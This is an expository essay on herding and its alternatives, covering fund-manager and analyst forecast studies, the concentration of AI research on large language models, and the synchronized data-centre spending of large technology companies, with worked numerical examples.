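Suppose eight of ten managers buy a company's shares in a quarter when half of all trades are purchases. The gap between 80% and 50% is 30 percentage points. Ten managers acting independently would produce an average gap of about 12 points by chance, so the herding measure is about 18 points.

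Lakonishok and colleagues applied this measure to 769 tax-exempt funds, mostly pension funds, and found an average of only 2.7 points. In a quarter when half of all trades were purchases, this would mean that about 53% of the managers trading a typical company's shares were trading in the same direction. The average was 6.1 points for the smallest companies. Lakonishok and colleagues concluded that pension fund managers did not herd substantially except in small stocks. *Mutual Fund Herding and the Impact on Stock Prices* (Wermers, 1999) found a similar average of 3.4 points for mutual funds, again with more herding in small companies.

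These figures reflect shared information as well as herding, since a profit warning can make nine out of ten managers sell even if none of them knows what the others did. Small companies are an ambiguous case because public information about them is scarce, which gives managers more reason to learn from one another but may also leave them all reading the same few reports.

Wermers found that the shares mutual funds bought together did better over the next six months than those they sold together. This suggests that the funds were acting on real information, though some of them could have obtained it by watching better-informed funds.

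A low average can also hide copying. If half the managers copy one prominent investor who is buying a company's shares and the other half copy another who is selling them, the measure shows no herding. It also counts managers without accounting for how much each one trades. The low figures make it unlikely that most pension funds herded together, but they do not show that managers decided independently.

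### Evidence from careers

Reputational models predict more copying among people whose jobs are at risk. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, tested this on analysts who forecast companies' profits for brokerage firms. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts, and also after bold forecasts, even after controlling for accuracy. Consistent with these incentives, inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus.

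Chevalier and Ellison (1999) found much the same among fund managers in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*. Younger managers were more likely to lose their jobs after poor results, and they held more conventional portfolios with less risk specific to individual companies. Prendergast and Stole's model predicts the opposite, that younger managers will be bolder. A possible reason, described by Marinovic and colleagues, is that young managers do not yet know how able they are, while older managers are more confident in their ability and exaggerate.

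However, inexperienced analysts may stay close to the consensus simply because they know less, in which case it is sensible for them to give their own views little weight. Bold analysts who were wrong also tend to leave the profession, so those who remain are more likely to be people whose bold forecasts were right. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that bold forecasts were more common among experienced analysts and those with a record of accuracy, and that bold forecasts were more accurate than herding ones. Both findings are consistent with career incentives, but also with better-informed analysts having more reason to disagree with the consensus.

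Dismissals are harder to explain by inexperience. If employers punish bold forecasts even when they are as accurate as other analysts' forecasts, young analysts have a reason to conform whatever they know. Job changes also help separate the two explanations, because they change an analyst's position but not much of her experience. *Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026) reports strong herding after analysts change employer, with no significant overall effect on their accuracy. The paper suggests that they may be responding to an unfamiliar workplace.

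The relationship between security and boldness may not be linear. Marinovic and colleagues cite a study by Clarke and Subramanian in which forecasters with the best and worst past results were the boldest. Analysts with excellent records can survive a mistake, and those who expect to lose their jobs anyway risk little by making one.

### How often forecasts overshoot

Analysts herd when they give their own information too little weight. *Who herds?* (Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, 2006) tests whether they do so on balance, without needing to see that information. Suppose the consensus is that a company will earn $1.00 per share, and an analyst's best estimate, given everything she knows, is $1.10. If she publishes $1.10, earnings should be equally likely to come in above or below her forecast. If she herds and publishes $1.05, her forecast will be too high less than half the time. If she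 exaggerates and publishes $1.20, it will be too high more than half the time.

Let $F$ be the forecast, $C$ the consensus before she published it and $E$ the actual earnings. The test averages how often forecasts overshoot on each side of the consensus:

$$S=\tfrac12\left[\Pr(F>E\mid F>C)+\Pr(F<E\mid F<C)\right].$$

Honest forecasts give a value of one half. A lower value indicates herding, and a higher one indicates anti-herding, in which analysts exaggerate their difference from the consensus.

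Averaging the two sides protects the test against shocks that affect all companies. Suppose an unexpected recession lowers everyone's earnings. Forecasts above the consensus might then be too high 80% of the time, and forecasts below it too low only 20% of the time, but the average is still 50%. General optimism among analysts cancels out in a similar way.

Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts anti-herd, publishing forecasts that overshoot the consensus in the direction of their private information. *Do German security analysts herd?* (2009) applied the same test to German analysts and also found anti-herding.

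Marinovic and colleagues found the same pattern in forecasts of economic growth that *Business Week* published under forecasters' names between 1972 and 2004. They estimated that forecasters put about 27% of the weight on their private information, when they should have put 13% on it and the rest on what everyone knew. In a model that allowed for both incentives, the contest explained almost all of this behaviour, and the effect of reputation was too small to distinguish from zero.

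A forecaster who sincerely overrates her own information would produce the same results as one who exaggerates strategically. Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their estimate may be too high if forecasters start from different beliefs about the economy.

*Do Financial Analysts Herd?* reaches the opposite conclusion using mergers between brokerage houses, which reduce the number of analysts following a company. In the study's model, a drop in the number of analysts makes forecasts spread out if each analyst wants to be near the others, and bunch together if each wants to stand apart. The evidence pointed strongly to an incentive to herd. This need not contradict the overshoot test, because an analyst may move towards her colleagues' forecasts and still, on balance, put too much weight on her own information.

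### Why two physicists found strong herding

Guedj and Bouchaud (2005), in *Experts' earning forecasts*, compared the spread of analysts' forecasts with the gap between the average forecast and actual earnings. They used data on about 2,800 companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between 1987 and 2004. They argued that if analysts were rational, the spread and the gap would be about the same size.

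Guedj and Bouchaud found that analysts' errors were about 7 times the spread of their forecasts for companies in the eurozone and its neighbours, 10 times for large American companies, 20 times for British and Japanese ones and 40 times for the full American sample. Elsewhere in the paper they give a range of 3 to 10, so the exact size is uncertain. They rejected the possibility that analysts agreed because they all had the same good information, since that would have made their forecasts accurate. They concluded that only copying could explain the gap between error and spread.

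They did not allow for analysts who all have the same poor information. Suppose everyone expects a company to earn 100 cents a share, and actual earnings typically differ from this by 10 cents. Each of many analysts also has an independent private signal that is typically off by 30 cents. Because this signal is so weak, an honest analyst moves only 10% of the way from 100 cents towards it. The forecasts then have a spread of about 3 cents, while their average typically misses actual earnings by 9 cents. The ratio of the miss to the spread is 3, even though no analyst has copied another.

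If the analysts exaggerate and move 20% of the way, the spread doubles to 6 cents and the average forecast misses by 8 cents, so the ratio of error to spread is still above 1. By Guedj and Bouchaud's standard these analysts are herding, but the overshoot test correctly identifies them as exaggerating, because their forecasts overshoot about 60% of the time. If an unforeseeable shock, typically of 30 cents, then hits earnings, the ratio rises to about 10 for honest analysts and 5 for those who exaggerate.

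| Many analysts with weak private signals | Spread of forecasts | Error of average forecast | Error divided by spread | Share that overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3 cents | 9 cents | 3 | 50% |
| Exaggerating | 6 cents | 8 cents | 1.3 | 60% |
| Honest, with a later shock | 3 cents | 31 cents | 10 | 50% |
| Exaggerating, with a later shock | 6 cents | 31 cents | 5 | 53% |

Marinovic and colleagues reject Guedj and Bouchaud's inference for this reason. The growth forecasts they studied had an average spread of 0.84 percentage points for a given year, while individual errors were typically about 2 points. Guedj and Bouchaud's comparison of spread with error would have suggested herding, but these forecasters were giving their own information too much weight.

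Another of Guedj and Bouchaud's results supports this explanation. Eleven months before a company announced its earnings, analysts' forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that earnings would be the same as last year. If analysts had so little useful information, honest forecasts should have clustered around the public expectation.

Copying can also produce high ratios. In *How does informational heterogeneity affect the quality of forecasts?*, Gualdi and De Martino (2009) simulated forecasters who learn from experience whether to use their own information or average the forecasts of ten peers. The ratio rose to about 5 when forecasters differed most in ability, and Gualdi and De Martino compared this with the values found in real markets. However, they calculated the ratio from squared errors, so a value of 5 corresponds to only about 2.2 on Guedj and Bouchaud's scale.

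The overshoot test can also miss herding. It excludes forecasts that equal the consensus, so it leaves out any analyst who copies the consensus exactly. The test takes each analyst's information as given, so it does not detect herding in the choice of what to study. If analysts all rely on the same company briefing because their colleagues do, their forecasts may still make full use of the little they know. The spread of forecasts would be small, and the test would find no herding.

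So analysts can agree too much as a group even while each exaggerates her private information. In the example, exaggeration makes each analyst's own forecast slightly worse but improves the average. Honest forecasts are all based partly on the same public expectation, so their average gives it too much weight. People who rely on the average may therefore benefit from some anti-herding.

### When AI executives and investors would face these incentives

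An executive at an AI company has a reputational reason to copy rivals if the people who can fire her or withhold funding are unsure of her ability and can compare her decisions with her peers'. They can compare hyperscalers' spending plans more easily than developers' unpublished research choices.

Copying rivals protects a chief executive's reputation most when competent people are likely to fail together. If she builds as many data centres as her rivals and demand for AI falls short of the industry's expectations, she can say that able people across the industry made the same mistake. If she holds back and demand booms, she has to explain why she alone missed it. Similarly, an executive whose company ran the same safety tests as everyone else will probably face less blame after an accident than one who relied on an unusual method, even if the unusual method was better.

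Uncertainty and long delays may increase herding. Marinovic and colleagues cite studies in which analysts herded more when conditions were uncertain and when they were forecasting further ahead. The results of many AI investments will not be known for years. But Prendergast and Stole's model suggests that an executive who is judged before any results arrive may prefer a dramatic change of strategy, because it makes her look well informed.

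Copying is less attractive to people whose rewards depend on standing out. A start-up founder seeking funds, or a laboratory trying to recruit researchers, may gain little from being the tenth to promise the same thing. The leaders of a developer that has fallen behind may take an unusual risk because an average result would leave it behind. These incentives encourage differences, but not necessarily ones that make AI safer. For example, a developer could stand out by releasing a model before testing is finished.

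The pressure to herd is clearest for a fund manager whose clients compare her results with an index dominated by AI companies. If she holds fewer of their shares than the index does and prices rise, she may lose clients before she can prove that the shares were overvalued. If she holds as many as the index does and prices fall, most of her competitors will have lost money too. A manager with a long record or patient clients can more easily depart from the index.

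Reputation can also affect when people admit a mistake. Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev, in *Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd*, model managers who keep bad projects going because closing them would reveal poor judgement. When a shock forces some firms to close projects, other managers use the opportunity to close their own bad ones, even if the shock did not affect them. An executive with a half-empty data centre might likewise keep it open until an industry downturn gives her an excuse to close it. The lack of closures would make such investments look sound until the downturn, when outsiders would learn of many failures at once.

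## The move of AI research to large language models

Large language models are neural networks that learn from text to predict what comes next. In 2022, fewer than 4% of the papers at five leading AI conferences had "language model" among their keywords, and by 2025 almost 19% did. This rise is consistent with herding, but also with thousands of people independently noticing that a method works.

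Klinger and colleagues measured how varied AI research was before this surge. They picked out the AI papers from 1.84 million articles posted by August 2020 on arXiv, a website for papers that may not have been peer reviewed. They then used software to sort the AI papers into more than 550 topics, based on which words tended to appear together.

They then measured diversity in three ways. Balance depends on how evenly the research divides among topics. The Weitzman measure adds up the distances between topics, which are large when two topics seldom appear in the same article, and ignores how common each topic is. The Rao-Stirling measure uses both kinds of information:

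$$D=\sum_{i\neq j}p_i\,p_j\,d_{ij}.$$

Here $p_i$ is topic $i$'s share of the research and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between topics $i$ and $j$. Suppose a field has ten topics, each at a distance of 1 from the others. If every topic has 10% of the papers, two papers picked at random are on different topics 90% of the time, so $D$ is 0.9. If one topic has 91% and the other nine have 1% each, $D$ falls to 0.17. The Weitzman measure is the same in both cases because all ten topics still exist. A field can therefore score well on that measure even when hardly anyone works on the alternatives to its main topic.

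The diversity of topics in AI research, as measured by balance and Rao-Stirling, rose strongly after 2012, as deep learning spread, and stopped rising in about 2017. The Weitzman measure mostly levelled off earlier. Klinger and colleagues found much the same when they identified AI papers differently, used another topic model or took equal samples of 1,000 papers a year, though a few of these checks showed a decline. But the measures mostly track proportions, and 60% of the AI papers dated from after 2018, so a topic could lose share while more people worked on it than ever before.

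Research involving companies was less diverse than other research on every version of the three measures, in repeated random samples of 1,000 articles from each group. The gap was less clear among 188 individual organisations, after adjusting for how much each one published. Only 5 of 18 estimates differed clearly from zero, though all five pointed to narrower research at companies. Google and Microsoft were among the institutions with the narrowest research, as were Stanford, MIT and other famous American universities.

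Articles involving companies received 26.5 citations on average, compared with 13.6 for other articles, and they still received about twice as many after adjusting for year, topic and number of institutions. This shows influence but not necessarily herding, since a researcher may cite a company's paper because its method works or its code is easy to reuse.

### The surge after 2022

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) examines 80,814 papers that the five conferences accepted between 2017 and 2025. The number of papers with a language-model keyword stayed below 340 a year through 2022, then rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise step by step, rose from 128 papers in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, grew smoothly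 from 138 papers in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025.

The conferences grew eightfold over the whole period, and reinforcement learning only kept pace, going from 5.6% of papers to 6.1%. Language models took a much larger share of the field, but other research also grew, with the number of papers without a language-model keyword nearly doubling between 2022 and 2025, from about 8,400 to 16,100.

In *How Does Research Evolve?*, Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026) examined 32,559 papers from 2015 to 2024 and found that topics related to vision and language models grew while several classical machine-learning topics declined.

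Counting keywords may understate how far researchers have converged on one design, because keywords record a paper's subject and may miss its method. Many computer vision papers now use the transformer, the design behind most large language models, and some reinforcement learning papers are about training language models.

The narrowing of computer science began well before the surge. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, compared the terminology in 100,000 random pairs of papers for each year from 2015 to 2025. They measured the distance between papers on a scale from 0, where two papers use the same terms equally often, to 1, where they share no terms. The average distance between computer-science papers fell by about 0.0019 a year until 2022, then by about 0.0011 a year, so the decline slowed around the time language models came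 into wide use. These changes are small because two random papers seldom have much in common. In mathematics and physics, the average distance barely changed.

Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the decline to computer scientists converging on areas such as deep learning and generative AI. Part of the decline may instead come from AI papers growing much faster than other papers on arXiv, which would make two random computer-science papers more alike even if AI research stayed equally varied. A more uniform format may also have contributed. The share of papers with the same five main sections in the same order rose from 25% to 55%, and in biomedicine Bekkerman and colleagues found that shared boilerplate accounted for most of an apparent decline in diversity.

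### Why a surge does not prove a cascade

Suppose 1,000 researchers each have a method that scores between 60 and 70 on the same public test. A new method scores 58 one year and 72 two years later. All 1,000 now have a reason to switch, and they will switch at about the same time even if none of them knows what the others are doing. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of 2022, may have had a similar effect, since anyone could try it and see what it did.

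Published scaling results are another kind of common information. Researchers had found that language models improve predictably as they get larger and train on more data with more computing power. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) call these findings "an empirical recipe for progress". If each of the last four tenfold increases in computing power cut a model's errors by a fifth, a developer can reasonably expect the next increase to help too.

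Unlike a rival's choice, a scaling result is itself evidence, and a laboratory with enough computing power can check it. A developer that buys more chips because of such results is not herding, even if all its rivals do the same.

But this evidence is lopsided, because researchers can only publish scaling results for designs that someone has scaled. A design that nobody has tried with more than a hundredth of the computing power used for the leading design has no comparable record. People who weigh all the public evidence sensibly, without copying anyone, may therefore keep favouring the design that received the most investment early on. If some of that investment came from herding, the effects of the herding could persist long after it stopped.

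Researchers do not keep moving into every fashionable topic. Khanbayov and Kurban identified 71 topics that in 2022 were new, growing quickly and spreading across conferences. Only 19 of them (27%) had at least tripled by 2025. Others levelled off, including federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. Still, the 27% was twice the rate for all the topics they monitored, so early growth did predict more growth.

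Khanbayov and Kurban use this pattern to suggest that researchers choose recent topics that are growing at least 2.5-fold a year, have reached several conferences and rest on clear foundational papers. A researcher who followed this rule against her own judgement would be herding. If many researchers did so, the topics would keep growing partly because people were following the rule.

### The hardware lottery

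Whether a method appears to work also depends on the machines available to run it. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) writes that an idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits existing hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Neural networks are Hooker's main example of an idea that failed at first and later succeeded. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to multiplying large tables of numbers, which these networks do constantly. Graphics chips were much better at it. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips. A researcher who gave up on neural networks in the 1990s because they performed poorly would have read the evidence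 correctly but wrongly concluded that the idea was bad.

Transformers suit graphics chips unusually well because they compare all the words in a passage with one another in a few large multiplications. Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, shows that transformers are mathematically a special case of graph neural networks, an older family of methods that pass information along the connections between items. Most graph networks use only some of the possible connections, which requires irregular lookups that graphics chips handle badly. As a result, these networks can take orders of magnitude longer to train.

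Luck does not explain all of the transformer's success. Joshi notes that its inventors wanted a design that could learn from Google's large translation datasets more efficiently than earlier networks, which read one word at a time, so speed was part of the aim. Transformers can also learn which connections matter. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) likewise argues that a good fit with the hardware does not make the transformer scientifically empty or prove that the alternatives were better.

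Once a design is ahead, chips and software develop around it. Hooker cites capsule networks, an attempt to fix some weaknesses of standard image-recognition networks. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on chips specialised for the usual operations. Designing a new chip typically took two to three years and cost $30–80 million, so chip makers had good reason to wait for evidence that an idea worked. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that text diffusion could face the same disadvantage.

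Software raises similar barriers. State-space models keep a compact summary of what they have read, so doubling the length of a text roughly doubles their work. The same change quadruples the work a standard transformer does to compare every pair of words. But *Scaling State-Space Models on Multiple GPUs with Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports that most mature tools for running models across several graphics chips were designed for transformers. A team that prefers state-space models may have to adapt these tools before it can compete.

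A researcher who chooses a transformer because it trains ten times faster on her chips is acting on her own evidence rather than herding, though other people's earlier choices helped to determine that speed. Switching to another chip supplier might not change her mind, because Google's AI chips, which Hooker discusses, specialise in the same multiplications.

### How researchers neglect alternatives without copying anyone

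Researchers can also crowd into one field because they compete for the same rewards. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) show this in *On the Direction of Innovation* with two researchers and two problems. Suppose solving the hot problem is worth 100 and solving the other is worth 60. A researcher working alone has a 50% chance of solving either problem. If both work on the same problem, there is a 75% chance that at least one will solve it, and they split the expected reward equally.

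| Where they work | What each can expect | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Both on the hot problem | 37.5 | 75 |
| One on each problem | 50 on the hot one, 30 on the quiet one | 80 |
| Both on the quiet problem | 22.5 | 45 |

Each researcher does better on the hot problem whatever the other does, so both choose it, although the total would be higher if they worked on different problems. The second researcher can expect 37.5 from the hot problem but adds only 25 to its expected yield. The other 12.5 is taken from what the first researcher could have expected working on it alone.

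If the quiet problem is worth less than 50, both should work on the hot problem. If it is worth more than 75, they will split up without encouragement. Between 50 and 75, both work on the hot problem even though they should split up.

When two researchers choose the same field independently, each would be glad if the other left. But in a cascade, news that a respected rival has joined a field makes it more attractive. One could therefore test for herding by asking whether researchers become more or less interested in a topic when they learn that a strong group has started work on it but has not published anything that would change their minds.

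Acemoglu argues in *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2011) that inventors can also neglect technologies they cannot yet sell, even if people will need them later. Kortum (2012), in *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"*, gives the example of electric cars, which offered inventors little immediate profit before a mass market existed.

Suppose a scientist can work on today's technology or on an alternative that has a 90% chance of replacing it next year. A success with either is worth 100 in each year that the technology is in use. There is an 80% chance that someone else will build on her success before next year. This would double its value, but she would receive none of the proceeds.

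A success with today's technology earns a researcher 100 now and an average of 2 next year, because it earns her anything then only if it is still in use and others have not improved on it. A success with the alternative earns her nothing now and an average of 18 next year. Society keeps the benefits when others build on her work, so the two successes are worth 118 and 162 to society. If her chance of success rises with the square root of the time she spends, she will spend 3% of her time on the alternative, although 65% would be best for society.

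Acemoglu suggests that having researchers with different skills, tastes and beliefs would be a partial remedy. Someone who is unusually optimistic about the alternative, or enjoys working on it, will pursue it despite the low pay. Herding would weaken this remedy, because optimists would start to doubt themselves when they saw that everyone else had chosen differently.

Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, add that firms race to complete easy projects of lower value, and also take on difficult ones if they can keep more of the benefit. An AI company might therefore hurry to improve a chatbot before a rival, and neglect a safety method that every rival could use for free. Bryan and Lemus warn that patents and prizes may not correct this, because the right policy depends on inventions that firms could have made but did not.

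### Which explanation fits best

Researchers had much of the same information and relied on the same inputs, which explains most of what these studies found. Language models produced striking public results just before the surge, and the longer decline in the diversity of computer science research is consistent with the spread of deep learning on graphics chips. Competition for the same rewards probably added to the crowding, especially at companies, which have the most to gain from reaching a profitable result first.

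The way the surge spread is also weak evidence against a simple chain of copying. Muntakim and colleagues found that language and vision researchers mostly build on work from their own communities. Yet large language models became one of the ten most common topics at CVPR, a vision conference that had no papers on them before 2020. A widely known result could spread between the two communities more easily than a habit people pick up from close colleagues. The evidence is weak because vision researchers almost certainly also knew how popular language models had become, and could have been following that popularity.

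Reputation may also play a part. Singer and Garzino Demo write that topping a public ranking of AI models can attract money and make a research team's careers, which they argue imposes "economic and reputational costs" on anyone exploring alternatives. A young researcher whose unusual design scores badly may look less able than one who slightly improves a popular model. But if the rankings measure something useful, employers may be right to value those improvements. Comparing researchers' choices before and after they get permanent jobs would help show how much of the conformity comes from career risk.

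The studies contain little direct evidence of a cascade. Counts of published papers cannot show whether researchers dropped promising alternatives after seeing what others chose, because people who abandon a project rarely publish the reason.

Such neglect can last for decades, as it did in medicine. Singer and Garzino Demo recount that doctors once had two theories of what causes stomach ulcers, excess acid and bacteria. An influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria, and research on them almost stopped until a few dissenters produced strong evidence for the bacterial theory in the 1980s. The doctors may not have been herding, since a misleading study that everyone has read can have the same effect, but either way most of the people who could have found the mistake had stopped looking.

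### Whether success justifies the concentration

Researchers may have concentrated on language models because that was the best choice. In 2020 Hooker doubted that making neural networks ever larger would be enough, and compared the effort to building a ladder to the moon. Progress since then has favoured the people who bet on larger networks. Language models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Even Singer and Garzino Demo, who criticise the field's focus on building single models, accept that these models outperform people on many tasks.

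Economic theory allows for cases where concentrating research is efficient. Hopenhayn and Squintani point out that in Bryan and Lemus's model, researchers can switch projects without loss and do not duplicate one another's work. It is then best for everyone to work on the most valuable problem, solve it and move on to the next. Concentration may also suit large models, because splitting the computing power equally among ten designs could have left all of them weak.

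The success of language models is good evidence that researchers were right to invest heavily in them, but much weaker evidence that they were right to invest so little in other designs, because nobody knows what those designs would have achieved with similar support.

Public rankings mostly reward capability rather than safety, so a design that was slightly less capable but much easier to understand or control would have looked like a failure. Acemoglu's model suggests that developers would neglect such a design even if they expected to need it later, because its benefits would come mainly after today's models had become too dangerous to rely on, and by then rivals might have improved on it.

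None of this shows that a safer design exists. Language models have some advantages for safety. For example, they write out much of their reasoning in words people can read, although what they write may not reflect everything that drives their behaviour. The field's concentration on language models has also allowed safety researchers to study one kind of system in depth.

A field can also keep most of its researchers on one design and move a few to an alternative. If progress rises with the square root of effort, moving 5% of researchers to an alternative would slow work on the main design by only about 2.5%. The alternative would make 22% of the progress it would make with everyone working on it.

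This calculation assumes that small efforts are useful. Klinger and colleagues raise the possibility that a research topic needs a minimum level of activity to survive. That minimum could be high for new AI designs, because the most serious safety problems may appear only in large, capable models, which few groups outside the biggest companies can afford to train.

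## Simultaneous spending on data centres

Capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power supply, barely changed at the largest technology companies between 2022 and 2023, then rose at all of them together. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, took the figures up to 2025 from five companies' accounts. For 2026, the table uses the companies' October forecasts, compiled by Fitzgerald, except for Oracle's, which comes from Wachter and Wachter.

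| Capital expenditure, $ billions | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 785–805 |

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each spent between 2.3 and 2.8 times as much in 2025 as in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 they spent over $210 billion between them, 84% more than a year earlier, and Fitzgerald thinks they are likely to spend a trillion dollars in 2027. Some of this money has little to do with AI. About a third of Amazon's spending that quarter, for example, was outside its cloud division. Microsoft's annual figures up to 2025 are for years ending in June, but its 2026 figure is for the calendar year, which exaggerates its increase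 from 2025 to 2026.

Wachter and Wachter put the five companies' spending in 2026 at about 2.4% of American GDP, well above the 1.5% that telecoms investment reached in the late 1990s. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) gave a lower figure in January in *Financing the AI boom*, estimating that AI investment had reached about 1% of GDP by mid-2025, similar to the American shale boom of the 2010s. But they counted only data centres and chip factories in the United States, and the hyperscalers' spending has roughly doubled since.

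### Debt and circular deals

These companies used to pay for data centres out of their profits, but this is becoming harder. Free cash flow is the cash left from a company's operations after capital expenditure. For the four largest spenders, it fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the following year, and in the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet had also committed to $924 billion of future purchases.

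Borrowing covers part of the gap. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI firms raised $243 billion from bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023. The firms also owed about $200 billion to private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system. Some of the debt does not appear on the companies' balance sheets. The Asset, a financial magazine, reported that Meta's deal with the investment firm Blue Owl put $27 billion into a separate company to finance one data centre.

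Suppliers also finance their customers. In circular financing, a chip maker or hyperscaler buys a stake in an AI developer, which commits to buying chips or computing power from that shareholder. Takshashila's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026) gives several examples. In September 2025 the chip maker Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which promised to buy millions of Nvidia's chips. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, acknowledged that "most of the money will go back to Nvidia". Nvidia's rival AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares as part of another chip deal.

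These deals are real transactions, because the chips exist and the developer can sell what it makes with them. But other companies treat a supplier's sales as evidence of demand, and in a circular deal some of the customer's money came from the supplier. A company that sees Nvidia's orders and concludes that demand for AI is strong may partly be responding to Nvidia's own optimism. Goldman Sachs estimated that circular deals could account for up to 15% of Nvidia's revenue by 2027, so most of its revenue would still come from other sales.

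### A contest in which everyone overspends

Companies in an investment contest can overspend without copying one another, because each gains partly at its rivals' expense. The BIS economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul applied this idea to AI in *The AI investment race* (July 2026). The extra spending is not all waste, since more computing power also makes the market bigger.

Suppose four companies' total revenue is $R=20\sqrt{Y}$, where $Y$ is their total spending, and each company's share of revenue equals its share of spending. If they spend 100 in total, they earn 200, and one more dollar of spending would add exactly one dollar of revenue. The industry as a whole should stop there, with a surplus of 100. But each company will keep spending until

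$$\frac34\cdot\frac{R}{Y}+\frac14\cdot\frac{dR}{dY}=1.$$

The first term is the revenue a company gains from a larger market share when it spends an extra dollar, and the second is its quarter of any growth in the market from that dollar. The solution is total spending of about 306, which earns 350 and leaves a surplus of only 44. The last dollar each company spends earns it a dollar, but 43 cents of that comes from its rivals' revenue.

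The overspending in this example does not require herding, because each company would overspend even if it could not see its rivals' plans, as long as it could work out what they would do.

How far companies overshoot depends partly on how much more customers buy when AI gets cheaper. The more their purchases grow, the more a new data centre serves new business instead of taking it from other companies. In the example, companies spend 3.1 times the best amount for the industry. If revenue rose faster with spending, in proportion to $Y^{0.8}$, they would spend 2.4 times the best amount.

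Rungcharoenkitkul calibrated the full model to company accounts and disclosed deals. In a conservative baseline, companies invest around 1.5 times the efficient amount, rising to around three times if customers respond less to lower prices. If these ratios applied to the roughly $730 billion that the four largest spenders plan for 2026, the excess would be about $240 billion in the first case and $490 billion in the second. Nobody has yet observed how demand for AI responds to price over many years, so it is unclear which estimate is closer.

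Competition also leads companies to commit too early. Suppose a data centre costs 100 and will earn 160 if demand turns out to be strong or 60 if it turns out to be weak, with equal odds. Building now yields an average profit of 10. A company without rivals would wait a year, build only if demand was strong, and make 30 on average. But if rivals build first, a latecomer might earn only 110 even in a strong market, so waiting would yield an average of only 5. All the companies therefore build now, and half the time they all lose 40 at once. In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, this rush for a head start makes a bust more likely.

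Debt makes the bust worse. A company that cannot meet a loan payment of 20 may have to sell some of its chips. AI chips are specialised, so the most likely buyers are other AI companies, which already have too many. If chips sell for half their value in use, the company has to give up 40 worth of them to raise the 20, and its sale lowers the price for the next company that needs cash. Circular stakes spread the damage further, because a hyperscaler that owns part of a failing developer loses both an investment and a customer.

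BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) uses the model to estimate the sector's surplus, which it defines as revenue minus capital expenditure and debt costs. The surplus shrinks as companies commit more capital, and it could turn negative if AI disappoints. In the four-company example, if revenue were half of what companies expected, they would break even after spending 100 but lose 131 after spending 306. The surplus excludes what customers gain from AI beyond what they pay for it, so a boom could still benefit the public even if the companies lose money.

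### Why a contest does not explain the timing

Contest models explain high spending better than they explain why companies raise spending together. In the simplest contests between several equal rivals, a company does best to spend slightly less when a rival spends more, because each extra dollar then wins it a smaller share. For example, if one of the four companies that each spend 18.75 to compete for a fixed market worth 100 raises its spending by 10, and two others keep theirs the same, the fourth does best to cut its spending to about 15.

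Hyperscalers instead often raise their spending plans within days of one another. One possible reason is that they all see the same good news and expect a bigger market. If the market in the example doubled in value, all four companies would double their spending. Another is that a company that falls too far behind may get nothing, so it would either match its rivals or give up. Companies that were copying one another would also raise their spending at the same time, so the BIS model does not rule out herding and shows only that high spending is not evidence of it.

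A clearer test would come if one hyperscaler withdrew from the race for reasons of its own, such as a legal problem. In the fixed-market example, the remaining three companies would each raise their spending to about 22, because each would have more to win. Companies in an information cascade might instead take the withdrawal as a bad sign and cut their spending. Executives who were following the crowd to protect their reputations would find it somewhat harder to justify their spending by pointing to their competitors.

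No hyperscaler has withdrawn yet. Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast by $5 billion in October, but it attributed the cut to other companies delivering capacity late, so the cut is not evidence that it doubts demand. Shortages can even increase spending plans. BIS warns that companies short of electricity and chips may sign long contracts to secure future supplies, which would leave them more exposed if demand is lower than expected.

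### A rational bet on higher productivity

Wachter and Wachter start from the opposite assumption, that companies invest only as much as the technology justifies. They then work backwards from the spending to what managers must expect. In their model, a company adds capital until one more unit is only just worth its cost, so the best amount of AI capital is

$$K^*=z\left(\frac{\alpha\,\Omega}{r+\delta}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

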